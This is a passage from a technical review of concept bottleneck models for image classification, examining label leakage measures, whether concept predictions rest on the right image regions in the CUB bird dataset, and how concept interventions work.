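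They also checked the CEM without fitting a probe. They rounded its scores and applied the nearest-species rule from the four-image example, using the class-level concept vectors. This gave the right species for 70.5% of photographs. It agreed with the CEM's own prediction for 79.5%, so for about one photograph in five the CEM predicted a species other than the one that best fitted its displayed list.

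### What the label loss does to concept scores

In the same audit, Saralajew and colleagues tested how joint training affects the patch-based model. The original version trains on the concept loss alone, and a probe then predicts the species from its frozen scores. The other version adds the label loss. Both use class-level labels, and in both the probe's only input is the scores, so no information about the photograph can bypass them.

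| Training | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Probe, unrounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss only | 90.4% | 83.2% | 42.8% |
| Concept loss and label loss | 70.6% | 72.4% | 55.0% |

The label loss made the scores much better at identifying species, but it raised the number of wrong concepts from about 11 per photograph to 33. Concept accuracy is 70.6%, below the roughly 80% that a predictor would get by marking every concept as absent. The AUC of 72.4% shows that the scores still contain a fair amount of information about the concepts, but the cut-off no longer separates present concepts from absent ones very well.

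Joint training doesn't always lower concept accuracy this much. In Koh and colleagues' bird models, it raised class accuracy by about four points and concept accuracy slightly. Those models could use the whole photograph, which may make it easier for them to find scores that satisfy both losses. The result also depends on the weight of the concept loss, and the patch-based experiment compares only one jointly trained version with the original.

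Saralajew and colleagues also argue that the size of concept scores carries information about the class label. In a standard CBM, each raw score is the product of the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. The two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. When the researchers fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but class accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

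They conclude that the lengths carry information about the species beyond the concepts. This may be true, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole collapse. The weight vectors are the same for every photograph, so fixing the lengths removes only one number per photograph, the length of its feature vector. It seems more likely that the label predictor also had trouble learning from scores limited to the narrow range from −1 to 1.

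### Concepts labelled by vision-language models

Leakage can be much worse when the concepts are poor to begin with. Debole and colleagues studied CBMs whose concept labels come from vision-language models, which are AI models trained on images and text together. These save the cost of human annotation. They compared five models:

- LaBo uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The similarity between the photograph and the description of a concept serves as the concept score.
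- The label-free CBM trains a concept predictor to reproduce scores of this kind.
- VLG-CBM trains a concept predictor on yes/no labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects described in words.
- A simple baseline trains on yes/no answers from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images.
- A standard CBM trains on human annotations.

All five used the same list of concepts. On CelebA, the task was to predict whether a person was labelled male or female from the 39 other attributes, which is much easier than the task with 256 classes. The table gives the results, averaged over five runs.

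| Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 95% | 75% | 41% |
| LLaVA baseline | 95% | 51% | 99% |
| LaBo | 97% | 38% | 42% |
| Label-free CBM | 99% | 41% | 53% |
| VLG-CBM | 98% | 32% | 92% |

The three published designs that use vision-language models had a higher label F1 than the standard CBM, but their concept AUC was at most 41%. Debole and colleagues write that AUC never crosses 50% on CelebA. This is true of those three designs, but their LLaVA baseline is just above 50%.

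These AUCs are strangely low. A constant score gives 50%, so 32% would mean that the model usually ranks photographs without a concept above photographs with it, and reversing every score would give 68%. The values look more like the area under the precision-recall curve, for which uninformative scores get roughly the share of positive concept labels. On CUB, where about a fifth of concept labels are positive, LaBo and the label-free CBM both scored 25%. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes where 5 of the 42 concepts are present in each image, the lowest score was 17%. Whichever measure was used, the models with the best class predictions had far worse concept scores than the standard CBM.

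LEAK is a measure that Debole and colleagues built from earlier proposals. It works as follows:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, with the weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of the first ℓ concepts, and another from the model's scores for the same concepts.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's, and count a negative difference as 0.
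4. Repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to K, average the differences, and divide by the largest average that was possible.

Suppose there are three concepts. Classifiers that predict the label from each concept's true values have F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and those that use its predicted scores have 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The differences are 0.3, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.183. The F1 scores for the true values average 0.667, so the largest possible average difference is 0.333, and LEAK is 0.183 / 0.333 = 0.55. The predicted scores for the two least relevant concepts contain a lot of information about the label that the true values don't.

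The LLaVA baseline's 99% may partly come from how its concept labels were produced. The prompt named the image's class before asking whether a concept was present. On CelebA, the prompt therefore gave the person's label, male or female, before asking about lipstick or a necktie, and LLaVA may have guessed the answer from that label.

On CUB, the label-free CBM had a label F1 of 68%, close to the standard CBM's 69%, but its concept AUC was 25%, compared with 91% for the standard CBM. Its LEAK was only 1%, probably because the true concept lists identify the species, so a classifier on the true values does very well and the model's scores can hardly do better. A low LEAK on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the label comes from the named concepts.

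Skirzyński and colleagues ran a more direct test with their robots. They replaced a label-free CBM's unrounded concept scores with its own yes/no answers. Every concept kept the same yes/no value, yet accuracy on these robots fell by 5 to 11 points, depending on which of three automated concept lists the model used. The lost accuracy must have depended on detail in the scores that rounding removes. The standard CBM with hand-made concept lists lost no accuracy in the same test.

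### Concept-task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Parisini and colleagues proposed two measures of leakage in 2025 that don't require training a classifier. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. Both measures use entropy, H(b), which is the uncertainty about b, and mutual information, I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces that uncertainty.

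Concept-task leakage (CTL) compares what the predicted concept $\hat{c}_k$ and the true concept $c_k$ reveal about the label y:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_k = \frac{\left[\,I(\hat{c}_k; y) - I(c_k; y)\,\right]_{+}}{H(y)}$$

The subscript + means that a negative difference counts as 0.

Inter-concept leakage (ICL) compares what two predicted concepts reveal about each other with what the two true concepts do:

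$$\mathrm{ICL}_{km} = \frac{\left[\,I(\hat{c}_k; \hat{c}_m) - I(c_k; c_m)\,\right]_{+}}{\sqrt{H(\hat{c}_k)\,H(\hat{c}_m)}}$$

In the example of the two yellow-breasted species, the true concept is always 1, so it gives no information about the species. If the species are equally common, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. A score of 0.61 for every A and 0.74 for every B provides that whole bit, so CTL is 1, its highest possible value. If every bird of both species also has a black bill, but the score for "black bill" has one value for A and another for B, each score determines the other, so ICL is also 1. Rounding the scores reduces both measures to 0.

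Moreau and colleagues measured CTL and ICL in a CBM that sorts illustrated news articles into topics. Concepts with high CTL tended to have high ICL too, and the least accurately predicted concepts had the most CTL. They took this as a reason to penalise only CTL in training, hoping that ICL would fall with it.

Real scores are continuous, so researchers have to estimate the mutual information, and the result depends somewhat on how they do it. CTL also takes one concept at a time, so the average CTL would miss two scores that each carry no information about the label but together determine it, as the two concepts do in the XOR task.

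Skirzyński and colleagues computed both measures for four models on the robot task, using one training run and the concept list that has no general concept for pointy feet.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Until someone corrects a concept, the ECBM in this benchmark predicts the type of robot directly from the image, without using its concept scores. Because the prediction doesn't depend on these scores, they contain almost no information about the label. Both measures use only the concept scores, so they make the ECBM look like the most trustworthy of the four.

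Another experiment in the same paper shows that this label prediction depends little on the concepts. When retrained without the concept parts of its loss, the ECBM classified the robots about eight percentage points more accurately than before.

The standard CBM's 0.052 is misleading in the other direction. Its concept detectors never train on the label, and its label predictor learns from true concept values. The model also lost no accuracy when the researchers gave the label predictor rounded concept predictions. The unrounded scores contain some extra information about the label, perhaps because uncertain scores are more common for some kinds of robot, but the label predictor doesn't seem to use it.

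CTL and ICL therefore measure what the scores contain, while the bypass gap measures how far the label depends on something other than the scores. A CBM can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other, so researchers need both kinds to know where the labels come from.

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage from class accuracy alone, as the amount by which a model's class accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. In the task with three hidden numbers, the CBM with sigmoid scores reached 98.4% against a limit of 75%, so its leakage is 23.4 points. They point out that it makes no sense to apply this definition to a model with a side channel, because the side channel is meant to raise accuracy above the limit. The definition also can't detect leakage on CUB with class-level labels, because the limit there is 100%.

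### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work that introduced CEMs, points out that real concept lists are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. A model without leakage can't use label information that is in the image but missing from the concepts, and few people will use a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives.

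The paper divides objections to leakage into three groups: that it makes corrections to concepts unpredictable, that it makes models uninterpretable, and that it is unsafe because the model may depend on spurious clues. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics who raise the second objection rarely define "interpretable" in a testable way. He accepts the safety concern but regards it as a general problem of neural networks.

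The proposal is to allow only "benign" leakage. Suppose that the model's representation of each concept has two parts, a part $\bar{C}_i$ that changes when someone corrects the concept and a remainder $R_i$ that doesn't. Let R be all the remainders together, C the true concepts, X the input and Y the label. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency means that the remainders contain all the information about the label that the image has and the concepts lack, or $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$.
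- Localisation means that what concept i contributes to the label is in the part that a correction changes, or $I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$. Here the subscript −i stands for all the other concepts.

To encourage the first condition, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the label loss that the model would have if every concept were set to its true value. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the minimum of this term is the uncertainty about the label given C and R, which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training can't change H(Y | C), so it can lower this minimum only by raising I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires.

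The loss does not guarantee localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it happens anyway because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from where its true value appears is simpler than storing a copy elsewhere. One result gives this some support: an ordinary network trained with the extra term, but without any concept loss, developed units that matched their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

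The main experiment used a version of CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compared an independently trained CBM, which leaks very little, with a hybrid CBM that had 500 extra unnamed units and the new loss term.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The hybrid model was almost 26 points more accurate at naming species and about equally good at predicting concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights each label predictor gave to each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points. Without the new loss term, a hybrid model shared only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that the hybrid model uses its concepts much as a model without leakage does.

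That last step is weaker than it looks because the concept scores lie between 0 and 1 while the extra units are unbounded, so a unit with a small weight and large values can matter more than a concept with a large weight. There are also 500 of these units, and many small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Since the hybrid model is right so much more often than the independent CBM, its extra units must decide the species for many photographs, and the 22 displayed concepts don't show which ones. It would be more informative to measure how much of the winning species' score came from the concepts and how much from the extra units for each photograph.

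In reply to this kind of worry, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful. A model without leakage would explain no more of the species from the same 22 concepts, and would be wrong more often. This is a good argument for using a model with leakage, but a weaker one for crediting its class accuracy to its concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but they want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before treating it as evidence that the concepts work. They ask them to report the accuracy of a probe on the frozen concept scores, the bypass gap, the label information in any internal vectors, and the accuracy that the annotations alone can support. Kalampalikis and colleagues similarly object that earlier models with side channels didn't account for how much the side channel contributes to each prediction.

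The two sides also disagree about whether CBMs need leakage on CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the full set of 112 concepts as complete, because each species has its own class-level list of concepts, and creates an incomplete version by removing some. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete as it stands, because the concepts that annotators marked in each photograph identify the species only about 37% of the time. On the first view, a CBM trained on all 112 concepts has little need for leakage. If CUB is incomplete, almost every published CBM on it depends on leakage to some extent, and the open question is how much of that leakage comes from details such as the exact shade of a bird's breast and how much from clues unrelated to the named concepts.

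## Correct concepts read from the wrong evidence

Leakage and bypasses affect how a label depends on the concepts. Separately, the concept predictions may be correct for reasons unrelated to the concepts they name. Suppose a bird's legs are behind a branch, the model marks "grey leg" as present, and the annotation agrees. The model can't have seen the legs, so it probably inferred their colour from the species. All three accuracies count this as a success, but someone who reads "grey leg" as a reason for the species has the inference backwards. The usual concept labels on CUB reward this kind of inference.

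### How a species gets its concept list

CUB's original annotations are instance-level. For each photograph, one crowdworker marked which of 312 attributes were present and how certain they were. The workers weren't bird experts, and Koh and colleagues found their answers noisy. Some workers would describe the same species' belly as red and others as rufous, a reddish brown.

To reduce the noise, they took a majority vote within each species. If the workers marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing". They then dropped the attributes that too few species had after the vote, which left 112 attributes.

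The vote removes many labelling mistakes, but it also removes real differences. Suppose a species has 30 photographs, 18 of males with yellow breasts and 12 of females with grey ones. The majority label is "yellow breast", which is false for all 12 females. The vote can also leave a species with no belly colour. If 12 workers call the belly red, 11 call it rufous and 7 call it orange, no colour has a majority. Koh and colleagues say the approximation is mostly true for CUB, with exceptions for hidden parts and for differences of sex and age.

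Saralajew and colleagues checked this by comparing the class-level labels with the workers' annotations of the same 112 concepts. The two agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs. They give three causes for the disagreements:

- Some parts aren't visible in a photograph, because of the bird's pose, an obstacle or low resolution, but the class-level label still lists their properties. Wings and tails are often affected.
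- The vote hides variation within a species, such as different plumage in males and females.
- Workers make mistakes. In one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker marked concepts for the body and tail.

An 18% disagreement is about 20 concepts per photograph. Doubtful annotations explain little of this. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the annotations that workers were definite about, roughly 55% of the pairs, agreement rose to just 84%.

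### The score of a model that reports what each photograph shows

A concept predictor that reproduced every worker's annotations exactly would have a concept accuracy of 82% against the class-level labels, only about two points higher than the predictor that marks every concept absent.

This predictor's overall concept accuracy would be close to zero. If mismatches were independent, the chance that all 112 concepts match would be 0.82¹¹², or about 2 in 10 billion. Mismatches do cluster, but not nearly enough to change the conclusion. The predictor averages 20 mismatches per photograph, so it could equal the standard CBM's 36.4% only if the photographs without a complete match averaged about 32 mismatches each. To equal the ECBM's 71.3%, they would have to average about 70.

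Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. This is probably right, although 82% is not a precise limit. The workers' annotations are an imperfect record of what the photographs show, and a model that read the photographs better than the workers did would agree with the majority vote more often. A CBM trained on the workers' annotations may be an example. It had 80.0% concept accuracy against those annotations but 84.1% against the class-level labels, which it wasn't trained on. It couldn't predict individual workers' mistakes, so it may have learned the typical annotations, which are also what a majority vote selects. Even so, 84% is well below the 95% to 97% that CBMs trained on class-level labels usually reach.

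The same audit also tested a CBM trained on class-level labels. Its concept accuracy was 94.6% against those labels and 81.1% against the workers' annotations. A model that perfectly predicted each species' class-level labels would score 82% against the annotations, about the same as the CBM.

The model departs from the species' lists on 5.4% of all pairs. If it departed from a list only when the photograph did, every departure would match the worker's annotation, and its score against the workers would be about 87%. Its actual score of 81.1% means that roughly 42% of the departures matched, compared with the 18% expected by chance. The model may therefore respond somewhat to individual photographs, or the workers and the model may both have had trouble with the same ambiguous concepts.

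Saralajew and colleagues take these cross-scores as a sign that the two sets of labels capture the same attributes. The scores are weak evidence for this, because a predictor that marked every concept as absent would score about 75% against the workers' annotations.

### The lookup predictor

The extreme case is a lookup predictor, which recognises the species in a photograph and outputs that species' stored concept vector without checking the photograph for any of the concepts.

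All its scores follow from its class accuracy. Since every CUB species has a different class-level vector, the predicted vector is right exactly when the species is right:

$$C_{overall} = A_{acc}$$

When the species is wrong, the predictor makes errors only on the concepts that distinguish the predicted species from the true one. If the two differ in d concepts on average, then

$$C_{acc} = 1 - (1 - A_{acc})\,\frac{d}{K}$$

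Concept accuracy is therefore at least as high as class accuracy, and usually much higher, because models tend to confuse species that look alike. The table gives the concept accuracy for two values of d. Because about a fifth of the labels are positive, two species picked at random would differ in at most about 36 concepts on average. For similar species, 10 is more realistic.

| Class accuracy and overall concept accuracy | Concept accuracy, d = 10 | Concept accuracy, d = 36 |
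|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 95.5% | 83.9% |
| 75.9% | 97.8% | 92.3% |
| 82.6% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

The last row uses the class accuracy of an ordinary network that Xu and colleagues trained on CUB without concepts. With a table of the 200 species' concept vectors added, that network would have an overall concept accuracy of 82.6%, compared with 71.3% for the ECBM. Its concept accuracy would also be higher than the ECBM's 97.3% if the species it confused differed in at most 17 concepts on average. On AwA2, where the concept labels also come from one list per animal, the ordinary network's class accuracy was 92.9%, while the ECBM's overall concept accuracy was 85.4%. A network trained without concepts could therefore have the best concept scores on both datasets once it was given such a table.

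Training on class-level labels pushes a concept predictor in this direction even without a label loss. Once the species s is known, the value of concept k is fixed at $c_k^{(s)}$, so the true probability of the concept given the photograph x is

$$P(c_k = 1 \mid x) = \sum_{s} c_k^{(s)}\,P(s \mid x)$$

If a photograph is 60% likely to show a species with grey legs and 40% likely to show one with pink legs, the concept loss is lowest when the model gives "grey leg" a score of 0.6. Anything that helps identify the species, including the background, therefore also helps predict every concept.

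Real models don't have to reach this ideal. With about 30 training photographs per species, it may be easier to learn what a yellow belly looks like, from the many species that have one, than to learn to recognise each species. The standard CBM is not a pure lookup predictor, because its overall concept accuracy on CUB is less than half its class accuracy.

The CEM in the audit also falls between a lookup predictor, which would always match a species' vector exactly, and the workers' annotations, which differ from their own species' vector in about 20 concepts. Its rounded concept vector differed from the nearest species' vector in 3.9 concepts on average.

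### Two explanations for the ECBM's lead

Xu and colleagues credit the ECBM's high overall concept accuracy to its use of relations between concepts. The lookup predictor suggests that the ECBM may instead recognise the species from any clue in the photograph and then fill in the concepts listed for that species.

Either process would pull the predicted vector towards one that belongs to a real species, so we can't tell from a high score which one occurred. But the difference matters to someone reading the list. If the model marks the belly as yellow because the breast is visibly yellow, at least part of the list describes the bird in the photograph. If the model fills in the whole list from the species, the list provides no independent evidence for the species.

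The ECBM could look up concepts from the species instead of reading each one from the image, since its class energy network can recognise the species and its global energy network links that species to a concept vector. With class-level labels, each species has only one correct vector in training, so a confident species prediction can pull all 112 concepts towards that vector.

The published results point in both directions:

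- The ECBM isn't a pure lookup predictor, because its class accuracy (81.2%) is about ten points higher than its overall concept accuracy. It must therefore have the right species and a wrong vector on at least 9.9% of photographs.
- Most of its lead doesn't depend on the direct route from photograph to species. Removing the class energy network cost only about three points on CUB, and on AwA2 overall concept accuracy rose slightly, from 85.4% to 86.4%.
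- However, this reduced model behaves more like a lookup predictor in another respect. Its class accuracy on CUB was 72.6%, less than five points above its overall concept accuracy, whereas the gap for the standard CBM is almost 40 points. The concept energy network may have learned to recognise species by itself, since training on class-level labels rewards that.
- The ECBM's lead over the best other model in overall concept accuracy is 32 points on CUB, 5 points on AwA2 and only 0.5 points on CelebA. In CelebA, each face has its own labels and the class is harder to predict than the concepts, so a lookup wouldn't help. But CelebA also has few concepts, which leaves less for relations between concepts to correct.

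An experiment with unseen species could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train the ECBM and a standard CBM on 150 of the species and compare their concept predictions on the other 50. Relations that hold across many birds, such as yellow breasts going with yellow bellies, would still help. A predictor that looked up the concept vector of a training species would always get at least one concept wrong, because no two species share a vector. If the ECBM kept its lead, that would support Xu and colleagues' explanation. Exact matches might be rare for both models, so a score that gives credit for groups of correct concepts would also be useful.

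Without any new training, researchers could also take the photographs where the ECBM predicts the wrong species and count how often its concept vector exactly matches that of the predicted species. A low count would be strong evidence against the lookup explanation, but a high count would be less conclusive because a model that used relations between concepts might also predict the vector of a similar species. Xu and colleagues ran neither test.

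### How much of the picture a concept score needs

Saralajew and colleagues investigated the source of concept predictions more directly by limiting how much of the image each score could depend on. Their local-patch model divides a 224-pixel-wide image into overlapping patches, compares each patch with a learned vector for each concept, and uses the highest similarity as the concept's score.

They trained this model with three patch sizes and also trained a version with a ResNet50, whose features can draw on most or all of the picture. All four versions used class-level labels and only the concept loss. A probe then predicted the species from the frozen concept scores.

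| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 83.2% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 74.0% | 15.9% |

Going from the whole picture to 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy by 5 points and probe accuracy by 29 points. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the concept scores came from outside a local patch.

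Some of that information may be legitimate. A small patch can't show the shape of a wing or a pattern that covers the whole back, so some of the lost accuracy comes from concepts that need a larger area. At 9 pixels, the model does worse than the always-absent predictor. Saralajew and colleagues also warn that changing the network may change more than the size of the patches.

The 33-pixel model's concept accuracy is still well above 82%. Since each score comes from one small patch, the model can't combine clues from the whole bird. But a single patch can be enough to identify a species if it falls on a distinctive part.

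### Body concepts located at the head

To find out which parts the 33-pixel model uses, Saralajew and colleagues took the winning patch for each concept and measured its distance from the part the concept names. CUB marks the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph. They counted a patch as correctly located if its centre was within about 34 pixels of the right part. They included only cases where the concept was present, the worker was fairly certain, the part was visible and the model had correctly marked the concept as present. This left about 70,000 cases for each version of the model.

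| Part named by the concept | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model located head concepts correctly 80% of the time and body concepts only 18% of the time. It mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. Birds' heads are very distinctive, and every photograph of a species has the same concept list, so a model that recognises the species from its head can predict both its bill shape and its tail colour. The model is therefore close to a lookup predictor that recognises species by their heads.

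Both versions of the model have the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from the labels. Instance-level labels reduced the ratio between head and body from 4.4 to 1.3, but didn't help much with tails and legs. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the picture, so a randomly chosen patch would be correctly located up to 7% of the time, and neither version does better than that on legs.

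Saralajew and colleagues also ran a stricter test on pairs of concepts that describe the same property of different parts, such as a yellow wing and a yellow belly. They checked whether the winning patch was closer to the right part than to the other one, which would happen half the time by chance. It was closer in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels, so even the better model rarely distinguished the two parts by location.

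Earlier work had found similar problems in models that use the whole picture. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The CBMs predicted "wing pattern" and "leg colour" correctly, but the map for wing pattern highlighted the entire bird and the map for leg colour missed the leg. Independent training didn't prevent the problem, as one would expect if class-level labels are enough to cause it.

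The maps are examples rather than a measurement, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turned the idea into a benchmark. It crops each CUB photograph to the bird and checks whether the strongest evidence for a concept is near the annotated part. Saralajew and colleagues report that most concepts in standard CBMs failed this test with each of eight image networks.

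### Hiding the relevant part

Another approach is to change part of a photograph and see whether the concept prediction changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) defines three measures of this kind:

- Locality leakage is how much a concept's prediction can change when someone deliberately alters the picture outside the concept's region. This is a severe test, but the altered pictures may look unlike any real photograph.
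- Locality intervention uses only changes that keep the picture realistic, and needs a large dataset to find them.
- Locality masking hides either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept. It requires only the location of each concept.

Under locality masking, a good model's concept prediction should change when the region it describes is hidden and stay the same when another region is hidden. Saralajew and colleagues report that on CUB, hiding either region changed the concept accuracy of a CEM and a probabilistic CBM by at most 3.5 points. If hiding a part had made the models mark all its concepts as absent, concept accuracy would have fallen by roughly 20 points, the share of positive labels. The models' predictions seem to depend very little on the regions they describe.

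Saralajew and colleagues ran their own test on the 33-pixel model and a CEM, both trained on class-level labels. For every concept that was present, they blurred the part it refers to and measured how far the score fell. They compared this drop with the effect of blurring a random area or an unrelated part.

| | 33-pixel model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of possible scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Fall after blurring the named part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
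| Extra fall compared with a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Extra fall compared with an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Cases where the predicted species changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The CEM's concept scores barely changed, even though its predicted species changed in almost a fifth of cases. Blurring the part that a concept names had almost the same effect on its score as blurring an unrelated part. Comparing the scores before and after would give a reader little idea why the predicted species had changed.

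The sigmoid function may hide part of the CEM's response. If a raw score falls from 6 to 4, the displayed probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. This is less of a problem for the comparison with the unrelated part, because the same function applies to both.

The 33-pixel model seems much better, but its average doesn't show how much it depends on heads. Blurring lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 and those of other concepts by only 0.135. The model's scores respond to local evidence, but the evidence it uses for a tail or a belly is often in another part of the image.

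In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026), hiding the relevant regions of a hummingbird raised the raw scores of several of the affected concepts. Two of the four concept predictions shown became wrong, but the CBM still correctly identified the bird as a green violetear.

### Models built to look in the right place

Several researchers have tried to correct the problem through training. Huang and colleagues add a loss that sorts the image network's units into separate groups, so that the units supporting one concept are less mixed with others. The loss doesn't need annotations of where the bird's parts are. They tested the model, LDCBM, by hiding the background of each photograph, which should leave the concept labels correct because the bird doesn't change.

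| Model, on CUB | Concept accuracy before | Concept accuracy after | Class accuracy before | Class accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 90.8% | 85.3% | 65.3% | 36.0% |
| CEM | 91.5% | 86.1% | 68.8% | 35.4% |
| LDCBM | 90.6% | 85.7% | 68.7% | 40.2% |

On pictures without backgrounds, all three models lost about five points of concept accuracy and nearly thirty points or more of class accuracy. LDCBM lost the least on both, but its advantage in concept accuracy is well under a point and each figure comes from a single training run. Its lead was larger on AwA2, where its class accuracy fell by 22 points and the standard CBM's fell by 30. Pictures without backgrounds are unusual inputs, so some of the loss may come from that and not from a reliance on background clues. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that well-organised units don't guarantee that a concept prediction rests on the intended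 visual evidence.

Other models compare parts of the picture with a learned prototype, a typical example of what a concept looks like. The 2024 trustworthiness benchmark came with a model of this type, which uses extra losses to keep its internal features aligned with the picture. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, use prototypes in a CBM without human concept labels, called LCBM. Training works roughly as follows:

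1. GPT-4o, a language model, writes a list of concepts such as "black beak".
2. CLIP scores how well each patch of a picture matches each concept, which helps to tie each prototype to the right concept.
3. The similarity between a prototype and each patch gives a map of where the concept is likely to be.
4. An extra loss pushes the concept predictor to rely on the same places as that map.

Jeon and colleagues compared LCBM with the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM on CUB, using human-drawn boxes and points that marked the true location of each part. "Part found" is the share of concepts whose highlighted region contained the marked point. "Overlap" is the area shared by the highlighted region and the box, divided by the total area they cover. "Box covered" is the share of the box that was highlighted. For the last column, they blacked out the concept's box and measured how much of the concept's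 score remained.

| Model | Class accuracy | Part found | Overlap | Box covered | Score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 73.2% | 65.3% | 28.3% | 37.6% | 87.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 76.5% | 53.8% | 22.7% | 30.6% | 90.4% |
| LCBM | 75.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% | 51.2% | 79.3% |

LCBM found the right part more often than the other two models, but its class accuracy was about one point lower than VLG-CBM's. Its lead in finding parts was much wider on photographs of cars, where it found 71.6% of them, compared with 38.3% for the label-free CBM.

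The improvement on birds is smaller than it first appears. LCBM covered much more of each box than the label-free CBM, but its overlap was only 1.4 points higher, which suggests that it highlighted larger areas, and these are more likely to contain the marked point. The highlighted areas are also computed in much the same way as the quantity that the extra loss adjusts, so that loss in effect trained LCBM for the test.

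Blacking out the part is a more independent check. LCBM's scores fell by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.11 for the label-free CBM and 0.09 for VLG-CBM, so its predictions depend more on the right region. But nearly four fifths of its score remained. Judging from the reported averages, a typical LCBM score fell from about 0.85 to 0.68, which would still round to "present".

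## What the accuracies predict about correcting concepts by hand

The three accuracies measure how well a CBM predicts without human help. In practice, someone may check its concepts, correct the wrong ones and use the label the model then predicts. In experiments, models with more accurate concepts and labels often do not respond better to these corrections.

### How a correction works

The Kentucky warbler described earlier had a score of 0.45 for "black bill", which rounds to "absent" even though the bill is black. An intervention on it has four steps:

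1. The CBM predicts its concept scores and a species.
2. Someone picks a concept and supplies its value, here "present". In most experiments, researchers take this value from the dataset's annotations.
3. The new value replaces the score of 0.45.
4. The label predictor computes the species again. The other concept scores stay the same.

The third step depends on what the label predictor takes as input. With independent training, it learns from 0s and 1s, so the corrected value can be 1. In the sequential and joint bird models, it takes logits instead. A logit of 1 is a probability of only 0.73, and a logit of 0 is a probability of 0.5, which favors neither presence nor absence. Koh and colleagues, who trained these models, therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits if the concept was present and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. If 5% of the training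 photographs had a "black bill" logit above 4.1, the warbler's logit would change from −0.2 to 4.1, a probability of 0.98.

They also corrected bird concepts in groups, such as all the wing colours together, because someone who says the wing is grey has also answered the questions about red, black and brown wings. They picked the groups in random order. If a photograph didn't show a part, they marked its concepts as absent.

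In a CEM, a correction replaces the blended vector for a concept with its "present" or "absent" vector. In the ECBM, the corrected values stay fixed while the model searches again for the species and the remaining concepts, so one correction can change other concepts.

### Knee x-rays

The x-ray models use grades instead of yes/no answers, so Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted grades directly with the annotated ones. They measured on held-out x-rays how much correcting each concept alone helped, then always corrected the most helpful concepts first. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error of the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

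They see this as a hint that a radiologist working with such a model might do better than either alone, but say that studies with people would be needed to show this. The annotated grades may also be unusually helpful in this dataset. The Osteoarthritis Initiative graded eight of the ten concepts only for people who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and Koh and colleagues recorded a 0 for everyone else. Any higher grade therefore means that the person had arthritis at some visit, which a radiologist might not know from a single x-ray.

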